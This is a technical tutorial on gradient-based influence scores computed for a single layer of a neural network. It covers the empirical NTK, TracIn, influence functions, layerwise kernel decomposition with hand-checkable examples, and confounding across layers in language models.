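# Attributing model behaviour to one layer with gradient-based influence scores

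## What a one-layer influence score measures and which claims it could support

A gradient-based influence score estimates how strongly training a neural network on one example would change the network's output on another. People use these scores to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, for instance to find the wrongly labelled photographs behind a classifier's mistake. The full calculation uses every adjustable number in the network, but it can also use only a chosen group of them (a *parameter subset*). If that group is one layer, the result is a *one-layer score*. A layer's part in a behaviour can mean several things, and a one-layer score directly supports claims about only one of them.

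### Layers, parameters, loss and gradients

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers into an output in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the network's parameters, and $\theta$ denotes all of them.

This network, small enough to check by hand, takes two numbers and returns one. The first layer has two units, with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Each unit multiplies the two inputs by its weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The second layer multiplies the two results by the weights 2 and 1 and adds the products. For the input $(1, 1)$ the units produce 1 and 2, so the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$. For the input $(1, 0)$ they produce 1 and 1, so the output is 3.

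Training adjusts the six weights. A training example $z$ pairs an input $x_z$ with a target, and the *loss* measures how far the output is from that target. Let $z$ be the input $(1, 0)$ with target 4, and let the loss be half the squared difference between output and target, which is ½ here. The derivative of this loss with respect to the output is the output minus the target, $3 - 4 = -1$, so raising the output slightly lowers the loss.

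A *gradient* is a list of derivatives, one for each parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which some quantity, such as the output or the loss, changes when that parameter changes and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this, using one example or a small batch at each step.

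### From one training step to the gradient kernel

Write $f(x)$ for the output on input $x$, and $\ell'(z)$ for the derivative of the loss at $z$ with respect to the output. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent on $z$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \ell'(z)\, \nabla_\theta f(x_z).$$

What does this do to the output on some other input $x$? Each parameter has moved a little, and $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much the output on $x$ responds to each. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up, and ignore anything that involves the square of the step. The result is the change to first order:

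$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, \ell'(z)\, \big[\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_z)\big].$$

The dot product in brackets is the *gradient kernel* $K(x, x_z)$. It is large when the same parameters push both outputs the same way. A kernel that uses gradients of the output, taken at the actual weights of a finite network, is called an *empirical neural tangent kernel*, or eNTK. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) derives it for infinitely many tiny steps instead of one. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) gives the version for a network with several outputs, where the kernel has one entry for each pair of outputs.

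A dot product is a sum over parameters. Group the terms of that sum by layer and the kernel becomes

$$K(x, x_z) = \sum_{l} K^{(l)}(x, x_z), \qquad K^{(l)}(x, x_z) = \nabla_{\theta_l} f(x) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_l} f(x_z),$$

where $\theta_l$ holds the parameters of layer $l$. No approximation enters here, only a regrouping.

In the small network, take $x = (1, 1)$ and the training input $x_z = (1, 0)$. The gradient for the second layer is the vector of unit outputs, which is $(1, 2)$ for $x$ and $(1, 1)$ for $x_z$, so the dot product is 3. For the first layer, each unit's gradient is its second-layer weight times the input. The gradients are $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ for $x$, and $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ for $x_z$, so the dot product is $4 + 1 = 5$. The full kernel is the sum, $3 + 5 = 8$, and the first layer's *layer share* (its score divided by the sum over all layers) is 5/8. At a learning rate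 of 0.01, the formula predicts that one step on $z$ raises the output on $x$ by 0.08, and the actual rise is 0.0803.

*Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* (Dandi and Jacot, 2021) starts from this split and extends it to the loss. When training moves in infinitely small steps, the rate at which the training loss falls is also a sum of one non-negative term per layer. The paper uses this to argue that early layers contribute relatively more to learning functions that vary rapidly with the input. The terms can also be grouped more finely than by layer. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) gives a formula with separate sums for each layer's weights and for its biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums), and *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) builds its kernel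 from one contribution per learnable array of weights.

### TracIn and influence functions

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, applies the one-step formula to the loss and adds up the results over training. For each step that used $z$, it multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the loss gradients for $z$ and the test example. A positive total means that $z$ helped lower the test loss. To avoid replaying every step, the practical version sums over a few saved copies of the weights (*checkpoints*), which may make it less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

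An influence function starts from a different question: where would training have ended up if $z$ had counted slightly more? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect on the test loss as

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The inverse Hessian raises the influence of $z$ in directions where the other training examples put up little resistance. The derivation assumes that the weights minimise the training loss and that this loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Deep networks usually satisfy neither condition.

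### Four claims that are easy to run together

Imagine a chatbot that has started to answer cooking questions in rhyme. Its training data include a rhymed recipe, and of all its layers, layer 12 has the highest one-layer score between that recipe and a rhyming answer to a new cooking question. Any of these claims might turn up in a write-up:

- Sensitivity: if training went on now with the rhymed recipe, the update to layer 12 would make the rhyming answer more likely.
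- History: the updates to layer 12 during training produced the rhyming.
- Computation: layer 12 does the rhyming when the chatbot writes an answer.
- Retrieval: ranking the training data by the gradients of layer 12 brings the rhymed recipes to the top.

The exact split supports only the sensitivity claim. If we train only layer $l$ with one small step of plain gradient descent on $z$, the output on $x$ changes by $-\eta\, \ell'(z) K^{(l)}(x, x_z)$ to first order. In the small network, at a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the first layer alone raises the output from 4 to 4.5, and one step on the second alone raises it from 4 to 4.3. These rises of 0.5 and 0.3 match the scores of 5 and 3 multiplied by the learning rate.

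The score doesn't measure how much a layer's past updates contributed to the model's behaviour, because its gradients are computed at the current weights. Suppose someone had reached those six weights by training only the second layer, with the first layer frozen from the start. The first-layer score would still be 5 out of 8, even though the first layer had never been updated. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that someone with only the final model can determine how sensitive it is to a training example, but not how much that example contributed during training. Garima and colleagues note that their own score has a value even for an example that was never in the training set and so cannot have shaped the model.

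A low score for a layer doesn't show that the layer is unused in the computation. For example, when the small network receives the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the first-layer score between them is zero. The inputs have no nonzero entry in the same position, so the dot product of their first-layer gradients is zero. But both outputs depend entirely on the first layer, and both would be zero if its weights were set to zero.

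A suggestive pattern in the scores also doesn't show that a layer contributes to the behaviour. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29. Researchers already know the algorithm learned for this task, in which the first layer turns $a$ and $b$ into sine and cosine waves. The dominant patterns (the top eigenvectors) of the eNTK matched those waves almost perfectly, but they also did so at initialisation, when the weights were random and the network could not add. Lin traces this to the first layer's kernel, which has as a factor the dot product of the two inputs being compared. That factor is zero unless the two inputs share the same $a$ or the same $b$, and this regularity in the data is enough to produce waves. Other patterns in the same kernel, matching waves in $a + b$, did emerge during training, so the eNTK does reflect some learning. Lin still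 calls the results correlational because the experiments included no *intervention*, a deliberate change to the model to see whether its behaviour changes.

Retrieval is the most practical of the four claims, and it can hold when the others fail. Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then scored each training image's influence on its own loss using only the last layer of a 56-layer network. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while influence functions and another rival method found fewer than half. The last layer is therefore a good place to look for bad labels, but this result doesn't show that the network stored them there. The last layer's gradient contains the gap between the predicted and the given label as a factor, so a label to which the network gives a low probability shows up in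 that gradient wherever the memorising happens.

The split also doesn't guarantee that one layer's scores rank examples in the same order as the whole network's. If we add a second training input, $(3, -2.5)$, to the small example, it scores higher than $(1, 0)$ on the second layer (4 to 3) but lower on the whole kernel (6.5 to 8).

### What each reading assumes

*Small steps.* The kernel formula drops every term that involves the square of the parameter change. *Early learning in large residual networks* (2026) points out that after one training step the new weights are linear in the learning rate but the output is not. In the small network, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a predicted rise of 0.80 and a true rise of 0.83. At 0.01 the gap is 0.0003, so a learning rate ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the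 first-order term dominates for one step or a short run of steps if the learning rate is fairly small.

Real networks bear this out for single steps. Garima and colleagues compared the predicted with the actual change in loss, step by step, for a network with 240,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. (They had lowered the learning rate in their experiments with digits to reduce noise, which probably helped.)

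The errors in first-order scores accumulate over a long training run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed single examples from single updates, retrained from there, and compared the effect on the final model with what first-order scores had predicted. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome (1 for the same ordering, 0 for no relation) was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but 0.21 at 0.001, even though the scoring method accounted for the optimiser. Wei and colleagues, who trained finished models further, found that first-order scores can start out accurate and get worse as the extra training continues.

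The formula uses the gradients at the moment of the step, so applying it to a whole run using only the final weights requires assuming that the kernel hardly changed during training. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), this is nearly true for very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small learning rates. As Halverson complains, a network in that regime doesn't learn features at all, because its hidden layers stay close to where they started. The kernel does change in networks of ordinary width, which is the starting point of *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025).

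The choice of checkpoint affects the scores. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, scores from the 30th checkpoint revealed a larger share of mislabelled deer and frogs, while scores from the 150th revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned different classes at different times. For the handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last one. Loss gradients are tiny late in training, so scores computed from the final weights can make a layer look inactive even if it changed a great deal over thousands of steps. Summing over checkpoints helps, and *path kernels* go further by accumulating the kernel over every step.

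The derivation assumes that the optimiser is plain gradient descent, and TracIn in its ideal form also assumes one example per step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls these assumptions together unrealistic. Batches cause little difficulty, because the gradient of each example in a batch of $b$ can be scaled by $1/b$. AdamW, the usual optimiser for large models, is harder to account for because it keeps a running average of past gradients (momentum) and scales each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients.

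Rescaling the parameter updates is enough to reverse a comparison between layers. If each parameter has its own fixed learning rate, the kernel becomes a weighted sum, which still splits by layer but with different shares. In the small network, doubling the second layer's learning rate changes the scores from 5 and 3 to 5 and 6, so the second layer now scores higher with the same weights and examples. AdamW's scaling isn't fixed, because it depends on the gradient of $z$ itself.

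Deng and colleagues measured how much accuracy influence scores lose when they assume SGD but the model was trained with AdamW. They continued training GPT-2, a small language model, with AdamW and scored the examples twice. Scores that assumed SGD had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true effects at the lowest learning rate they tried, and scores that followed AdamW's updates reached 0.84. The scores covered whole networks, so they don't show how the error is distributed across layers. *ExPLAIND* (2025) derives a path kernel for AdamW's updates, so the mismatch can be avoided.

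The kernel is additive across layers, but the network's behaviour is additive only to first order. At a learning rate of 0.1, training the two layers of the small network separately raises the output by 0.5 and 0.3, while training them together raises it by 0.83. The extra 0.03 can't be attributed to either layer alone, because it arises when the new second-layer weights multiply the new first-layer outputs. At a learning rate of 1, the increases are 5 and 3 separately and 11 together, so this interaction accounts for more than a quarter of the combined change.

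Dividing an influence score cleanly among layers requires two further conditions. First, every parameter must belong to exactly one layer. Some language models don't meet this condition because they use the same matrix for input words at the bottom and output words at the top. That matrix's gradient is the sum of the gradients from each use, so the dot product of two such sums contains cross terms that mix the uses. Second, the score must be a plain dot product. An influence function puts the inverse Hessian between the two gradients, and unless the curvature between layers is zero, that matrix multiplies one layer's gradient by another's.

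## Computing the score for a chosen layer

The one-layer score for a pair of examples comes out of a short procedure:

1. Choose the output to explain.
2. Choose the parameter subset.
3. Compute each example's own gradient of that output with respect to those parameters.
4. Take the dot product of the two gradients.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all the other layers and keep the results.

A score of 4 means little unless the other layers' scores are also known, since those could be 0.4 or 400. Scoring every layer takes little extra computation, because one backward pass through the network yields all the layers' gradients. The scores can then be used to check for missing or double-counted parameters, because they must add up to the dot product of the two complete gradients.

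### Which output to explain

Classifiers and language models have one output, a *logit*, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Someone who wants to know why a model answered "Paris" could compute the gradient of the logit for "Paris", of the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", or of the loss on the correct answer. A difference is often more informative than a single logit, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the score is meant to predict the effect of training, the gradient for the training example should be the gradient of the loss, because the optimiser uses it to update the model.

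The choice of outputs can determine whether a layer's score is zero. The last matrix of a language model, the *unembedding*, has one row of weights per word, and a word's logit depends directly on only that row. If the test output is the logit for "Paris" and the training output is the logit for "Rome", the two gradients are nonzero in different rows, so the unembedding's score is exactly zero, as Lin's formula for this matrix confirms. If the test output is instead the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", the gradients overlap in the "Rome" row. If both outputs are losses, the gradients overlap in every row, because softmax makes each loss depend on all the logits.

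For classifiers, *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a method for tracing predictions to training data, uses the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that answer. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is the log-odds gradient times $-(1-p)$. This factor is the same for all layers, so loss and log-odds give the same layer shares for any one pair of examples. At $p = 0.99$, however, the loss gradient is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient, so log-odds are the better choice for a model that is already confident.

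### Activations times backward signals

Most of the weights in a modern network sit in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a vector of activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $s = Wa$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the network's output only through $s_i$, to which it contributes $W_{ij}a_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}\, a_j = \delta_i\, a_j.$$

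The vector $\delta$ is the *backward signal*, which lists how strongly the output responds to each of the numbers the layer produces. The gradient is therefore a table of every entry of $\delta$ times every entry of $a$, which is the *outer product* $\delta a^{\top}$. Take a second example with activations $a'$ and backward signal $\delta'$, and the dot product of the two gradients factors:

$$K^{(l)}(x, x') = \sum_{i,j} \delta_i a_j\, \delta'_i a'_j = (\delta \cdot \delta')\,(a \cdot a').$$

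The one-layer score is exactly the product of two dot products, one between the two examples' backward signals and one between their activations, so it is zero if either dot product is zero. A pair of examples scores high if the layer receives similar activations for both and the output responds similarly to the layer's results. The activations depend on earlier layers and the backward signal on later ones, which matters when interpreting the score. A bias fits the same formula if we append a constant 1 to the activations, which changes the second factor to $a \cdot a' + 1$.

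Both vectors are available during ordinary training. *Influence functions*, a tutorial with PyTorch code, explains how to save them using two small functions called hooks. One hook stores the layer's input on the forward pass, and the other stores the derivative with respect to the layer's output on the backward pass.

### A worked example

The factors are easy to see in a simpler network that, unlike the earlier one, doesn't replace negative sums with zero. It computes $f(x) = v \cdot (Wx)$. The first layer, the matrix $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged, and the output layer, $v = (1, 1)$, adds the results. The training inputs are $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, and the test input is $T = (1, 1)$, for which the output is 3.

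The output layer receives $Wx$, which is $(2, 0)$ for $A$, $(0, 1)$ for $B$ and $(2, 1)$ for $T$. Its backward signal is 1 because its result is the output. Its scores are therefore $(2, 1) \cdot (2, 0) = 4$ for $A$ and $(2, 1) \cdot (0, 1) = 1$ for $B$. The first layer receives the raw inputs, and its backward signal is $v$ for every example. The dot product of the backward signals is $v \cdot v = 2$, and the dot products of the inputs are $T \cdot A = 1$ and $T \cdot B = 1$, so the score at this layer is $2 \cdot 1 = 2$ for both examples.

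| Training input | Output layer $v$ | First layer $W$ | Total | Output layer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (1, 0)$ | 4 | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| $B = (0, 1)$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% |

A small training step confirms the scores for $A$. Adding 0.01 times the gradient for $A$ to the output layer alone changes $v$ to $(1.02, 1)$, which raises the output on $T$ from 3 to 3.04. The same step on the first layer alone raises it to 3.02.

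Layer shares make sense only when the scores have the same sign. For the training input $(1, -2)$, the output layer scores 2 and the first layer scores −2. The total is zero, so each layer's share is undefined, even though a step on either layer alone would change the output. In such cases it is better to report the scores themselves.

### Sequences

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and applies the same matrix at every position. The gradient is then a sum of outer products, one per position, and the dot product of two such sums contains every pair of positions:

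$$K^{(l)}(x, x') = \sum_{t}\sum_{t'} (\delta_t \cdot \delta'_{t'})\,(a_t \cdot a'_{t'}).$$

A text of 100 tokens and one of 200 produce 20,000 token pairs, including pairs of tokens at different positions. Suppose the small network reads two inputs in a row and adds its outputs, and we compare the sequence $A, B$ with the sequence $B, A$. The first layer scores 4, all of it from pairs of inputs at different positions. A pair's term can also be negative, so a low total may include large terms that cancel.

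If the output is a logit at the last position, only that position has a nonzero backward signal in layers after the last stage that moves information between positions. For these layers, the double sum reduces to a single product again, as in Lin's formulas for the late layers of a small language model.

*Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the sum, which makes the score easier to compute and interpret. It first adds the test example's outer products into one matrix $G$. Each position $t$ of the training example then contributes $\delta_t^{\top} G\, a_t$, one number per training token.

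### What counts as a layer

Most language models are *Transformers*, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, each block contains seven weight matrices: query, key, value and output in the attention part, and gate, up and down in the MLP. "Layer 5" in a write-up may mean the whole block or one of these matrices. Hu and colleagues, for example, use "layer" to mean a single matrix.

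The difference matters because a block's score is the sum of its matrices' scores and can follow just one of them. While fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, Hu and colleagues scored small batches of candidate training examples against a target example, matrix by matrix. In all four combinations of training and target data that they tried, the down matrix of one of the first two blocks had scores 22 to 38 times as large as those of the value matrix, the next largest in that block. Its ranking of the candidates closely matched the whole network's, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.94. The query and key matrices ranked the candidates almost independently of the whole network, with correlations of at most 0.22 when averaged over blocks. Someone with only the block totals would miss this disagreement. It is safer to score each matrix and add up afterwards, since a sum can't be taken apart later. (Whether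 to rescale the scores before adding them is a separate question.)

Matrices from the same part of a network can also produce different patterns. Lin repeated the experiment on adding $a$ and $b$ modulo 29 with a one-block Transformer. The dominant patterns in the kernel of the matrix leading into the MLP matched waves in $a$ and $b$ separately. For the matrix leading out of the MLP, the top group of patterns matched those same waves and the next group matched waves in $a + b$. For the unembedding, the $a + b$ group came first. Lin examined each matrix separately because the kernels differed in size by orders of magnitude and the largest ones dominated the full kernel.

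The score for attention weights depends on how attention is distributed across the tokens. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) derive the gradients of a simplified Transformer in which one matrix serves as both query and key. The gradient for this matrix is again an outer product, with the query vector as the activation. The backward signal contains the spread of the token vectors, weighted by how much attention each token gets. If all the attention is on one token, the spread is zero, and so is the matrix's score, even when the answer depends entirely on attending to that token.

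According to *Influence functions*, Anthropic's study of influence functions for large language models covered only the MLP weights. A layer comparison based on scores for only those weights can't include attention.

### Tied embeddings

Many language models have a *tied* matrix, which serves as both the unembedding and the embedding (the table that gives each input token its vector). With $G = G_{\text{in}} + G_{\text{out}}$ for the gradients from the two uses, its score for two examples, cross terms included, is

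$$G \cdot G' = G_{\text{in}} \cdot G'_{\text{in}} + G_{\text{out}} \cdot G'_{\text{out}} + G_{\text{in}} \cdot G'_{\text{out}} + G_{\text{out}} \cdot G'_{\text{in}}.$$

Each row of the matrix belongs to one token. If the output is a single logit, $G_{\text{out}}$ is nonzero only in the row of the predicted token, while $G_{\text{in}}$ is nonzero only in the rows of tokens that appear in the text. The last two terms can therefore be nonzero only when one text contains the token whose logit we measure on the other. For example, they can contribute to the score between a training text that mentions Paris and a test question whose answer is "Paris". If the outputs are losses, $G_{\text{out}}$ is nonzero in every row, so the last two terms are rarely zero.

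The cross terms can be as large as the other two terms together. The smallest tied network is $f(x) = w \cdot w \cdot x$, which uses one weight twice. If $w = 1$ and two inputs both equal 1, each use contributes 1 to the gradient for each input, so each full gradient is 2 and the score is 4. Each use accounts for 1 of that score, and the cross terms account for the remaining 2.

There is no mathematical basis for assigning the cross terms to the bottom or the top of the network. A reasonable solution is to treat the matrix as two copies with equal values, one for the input and one for the output, compute a gradient for each, and report the input, output and cross terms separately. Lin's small Transformer already had separate input and output matrices, so it didn't have this problem.

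### LoRA adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model while its original weights stay frozen. It adds to a frozen matrix $W$ the product $L_B L_A$ of two thin trainable matrices, the A and B matrices in LoRA's usual notation. The layer then computes $Wa + L_B(L_A a)$. Both thin matrices are linear maps, so the identity applies to each, as Hu and colleagues note:

$$K^{(L_B)} = (\delta \cdot \delta')\,(L_A a \cdot L_A a'), \qquad K^{(L_A)} = (L_B^{\top}\delta \cdot L_B^{\top}\delta')\,(a \cdot a').$$

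Training normally starts with random values in $L_A$ and zeros in $L_B$, so the adapter has no effect at first. While $L_B$ is zero, the second expression is zero for every pair of examples. A score of zero for an A matrix at the first checkpoint is therefore a result of the initialization and is not evidence about the data or the task.

The score of the B matrix also depends on the starting values, because $L_B$ receives the activations only after the random $L_A$ has transformed them. Suppose we attach an adapter to $W$ in the worked example, with $L_A = (1, 0)$ and $L_B$ zero. The adapter gives training input $A$ a score of 2 but $B$ a score of 0, because $L_A$ discards the second number. With $L_A = (1, 1)$, it would give both a score of 4. The full matrix $W$ gives both a score of 2. If training later moves $L_B$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, the A matrix's score rises from 0 to 1 for both inputs.

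An adapter's score describes the effect of training the adapter further. Scoring the layer's own weights requires the gradient with respect to $W$, which can be computed even though $W$ is frozen.

### Cost

The direct method stores every gradient, which quickly becomes impossible. In Lin's example of a model with 100 million parameters, 1,000 examples and 100 outputs, the table of all the derivatives (the *Jacobian*) would need 40,000 GB. One layer of a million parameters would need 400 GB, and choosing a single output per example would reduce that to 4 GB.

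For linear layers, the identity removes the need to store gradients. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which estimates the value of training examples while a model trains, puts the examples into one batch and runs a single backward pass on the sum of their losses. This normally gives only the batch's combined gradient, but the saved activations and backward signals are enough to compute the gradient dot product for every pair of examples. The method requires that examples don't affect each other's activations, so it doesn't work with batch normalisation, which adjusts activations using averages over the batch.

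Long texts weaken the advantage, because the number of position pairs grows with the square of the length. For texts of $n$ tokens and a matrix of size $d_1 \times d_2$, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* recommends the identity when $2n^2 < d_1 d_2$, to save memory, and full gradients otherwise. The better choice can differ between matrices of the same model. At 1,024 tokens, $2n^2$ is about 2.1 million. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 768 × 3,072 MLP matrix has 2.4 million entries, so the identity saves memory, but a 768 × 768 attention matrix has only 0.6 million, so the full gradient is smaller. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) describes the same approach for gradient norms, choosing the less demanding calculation for each layer.

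Hu and colleagues add that the identity also requires more arithmetic than full gradients when there are many test examples. By their count, it requires less only if the number of test examples times the text length is below about half the layer's width. Their rearrangement with the matrix $G$ avoids the quadratic growth and, when the text length is below the layer's width, needs less memory than storing every training gradient.

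The identity doesn't apply directly to Adam, the optimiser AdamW builds on. Because Adam scales each parameter's step separately, its update is generally not an outer product, so the dot product with a test gradient doesn't factor. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by approximating Adam's update as a linear combination of the current gradient and past averages. The method processed about 88 examples per second, compared with 26 for a naive implementation.

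*Lanczos iteration* can find the dominant patterns in a kernel $K = JJ^{\top}$ without storing the kernel or the Jacobian $J$. It repeatedly multiplies $K$ by a vector $u$, which takes two steps. The first computes $J^{\top}u$, a weighted sum of gradients, and the second multiplies the result by $J$. Automatic differentiation can do both steps without forming $J$. Lin used $2k$ such products to approximate the top $k$ patterns, and found 25 for one MLP matrix in each of the 18 blocks of Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. To avoid handling 262,144 logits, Lin worked with the 640 numbers from which the unembedding computes them. The same multiplication can also produce individual scores. If $u$ has a 1 for the test example and zeros elsewhere, $Ku$ lists that example's scores against all the others.

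*Random projection* compresses each gradient to $k$ numbers. Park and colleagues do this by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that, with high probability, this approximately preserves dot products up to a known scale factor. The typical error is about the product of the two gradients' norms divided by $\sqrt{k}$. With $k = 4{,}096$, that is 1/64 of the product, which is small relative to the score when the gradients point in similar directions but can exceed it when they are almost perpendicular.

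One-layer scores require projecting each layer's gradient separately, because projecting the complete gradient mixes the entries of all layers and the layer scores can't be recovered afterwards. Hu and colleagues compress each matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers directly from the activations and backward signals, so they never have to store the full gradient in memory.

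## Why one layer's score reflects what other layers do

The formula for a linear layer's score, $(\delta \cdot \delta')(a \cdot a')$, doesn't contain the layer's own weights. Earlier layers compute the activations $a$ and $a'$, and later layers shape the backward signals $\delta$ and $\delta'$. Weights elsewhere in the network can therefore determine how large a one-layer score is, or how it ranks training examples. This is called *confounding across layers*, and it makes a high score weak evidence that the layer itself produces the behaviour.

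### The two routes in a small network

The network from the worked example computes $f(x) = v \cdot (Wx)$ with $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$. For the test input $T = (1, 1)$, the output layer $v$ has a score of 4 with training input $A = (1, 0)$ and 1 with $B = (0, 1)$. This difference comes from $W$, which doubles the first number of each input, and not from anything the output layer has learned. If we keep $v$ the same but replace $W$ with the identity matrix, which passes inputs on unchanged, both scores become 1.

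Later layers affect an earlier layer's scores through the backward signal. The first layer's backward signal is $v$. If we restore the original $W$ and triple $v$ to $(3, 3)$, the dot product $v \cdot v$ rises from 2 to 18, and the first layer's scores rise ninefold, although $W$ is the same as before.

| Network | Output layer's scores for $A$ and $B$ | First layer's scores for $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|
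| Original | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| $W$ replaced by the identity | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| $v$ tripled | 4 and 1 | 18 and 18 |

Each change altered the other layer's scores but not the changed layer's own. A layer's weights can affect its own score only through a later nonlinear step, such as a unit that outputs zero when its sum is negative.

Tripling $v$ multiplied both of the first layer's scores by the same number, so the scores for $A$ and $B$ remained equal. In a network with nonlinear units, later layers can also change the ranking. Suppose the first layer replaces negative sums with zero, and the training inputs are $C = (2, -1)$ and $D = (-1, 2)$. Both have a dot product of 1 with $T$. $C$ activates only the first unit, $D$ activates only the second, and $T$ activates both, so the first layer's score is $v_1^2$ for $C$ and $v_2^2$ for $D$. The first layer's ranking of $C$ and $D$ therefore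 depends entirely on the output layer's weights, with scores of 9 and 1 when $v = (3, 1)$ but 1 and 9 when $v = (1, 3)$.

The activations a layer receives can make examples look more alike in late layers than in early ones. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network to classify news articles. They measured the average cosine similarity between the loss gradients of two examples and found 0.035 in the first layer, 0.075 in the second, 0.21 in the third and 0.23 in the last. They argue that this happens because the activations reaching the last layer contain "shared logic" common to many examples. A similarity of 0.2, which is about average for that network's last layer, would be unusually high in its first.

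### The two ends of a language model

The embedding receives only the identity of each token. Its activation factor is 1 for two positions with the same token and 0 otherwise, so the rest of its score comes from backward signals. Yeh and colleagues used this to build a tracing method that adds up the gradient dot products for the words two texts share. They worried that word embeddings might contain too little high-level information, but found that the gradients don't have this weakness, possibly because they pass through the higher layers. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which uses input-embedding gradients to trace a model's stated confidence to training texts, makes the same point.

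The gradients of one matrix carry information from the whole network, which is convenient for retrieval but a problem for attribution. A high embedding-layer score between two texts can reflect an analysis of the sentences that only later layers carry out.

At the other end, the unembedding's score depends only on activations if the output is a single logit. The logit for "Paris" is the dot product of one row of the matrix with the final activations $r(x)$. Its gradient with respect to that row is $r(x)$, so the kernel is

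$$K(x, x') = r(x) \cdot r(x').$$

This kernel is exactly the similarity matrix of the activations entering the unembedding, as Lin notes. It wouldn't change if we set the whole unembedding to zero, even though the model could then no longer predict anything.

### Lin's experiment with modular addition

Such a kernel can easily mislead. We can see this in the Transformer that Lin trained to add two numbers modulo 29, because we can check the kernel's patterns against the known algorithm.

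The dataset is all 841 pairs of numbers from 0 to 28. The network receives three tokens ($a$, $b$ and an equals sign) and predicts the sum at the last position. Lin used one block with 64-number activations, four attention heads, 256 hidden units in the MLP and no layer normalisation. Trained on half of the pairs, the network fitted those first and learned to solve the others later, in a delayed jump known as grokking.

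In this algorithm, the embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines at a few key frequencies $\omega$, which vary from one training run to the next. The attention and MLP layers combine them into $\cos(\omega(a+b))$ and $\sin(\omega(a+b))$. The MLP's output matrix and the unembedding then produce $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$. The cosines at different frequencies reinforce each other when $c$ is the correct answer and interfere destructively otherwise.

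Lin's main run had two key frequencies, which give four *input features*, such as $\cos(\omega a) + \cos(\omega b)$, and four *sum features*, such as $\cos(\omega(a+b))$. For each parameter subset, Lin took the top five eigenvectors of the kernel, each of which assigns one number to every pair $(a, b)$. The overlap with a family of features is the sum of the squared dot products between the eigenvectors and the features, all scaled to unit length. An overlap of 4 means that the eigenvectors span the whole family. Random vectors had overlaps of 0.10 to 0.16.

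| Parameter subset | Eigenvectors | Overlap with input features | Overlap with sum features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention value and output matrices | top five | 3.86 | 0.12 |
| Matrix into the MLP | top five | 3.89 | 0.05 |
| Matrix out of the MLP | top five | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| Matrix out of the MLP | next four | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| Unembedding | top five | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Unembedding | next four | 3.92 | 0.00 |

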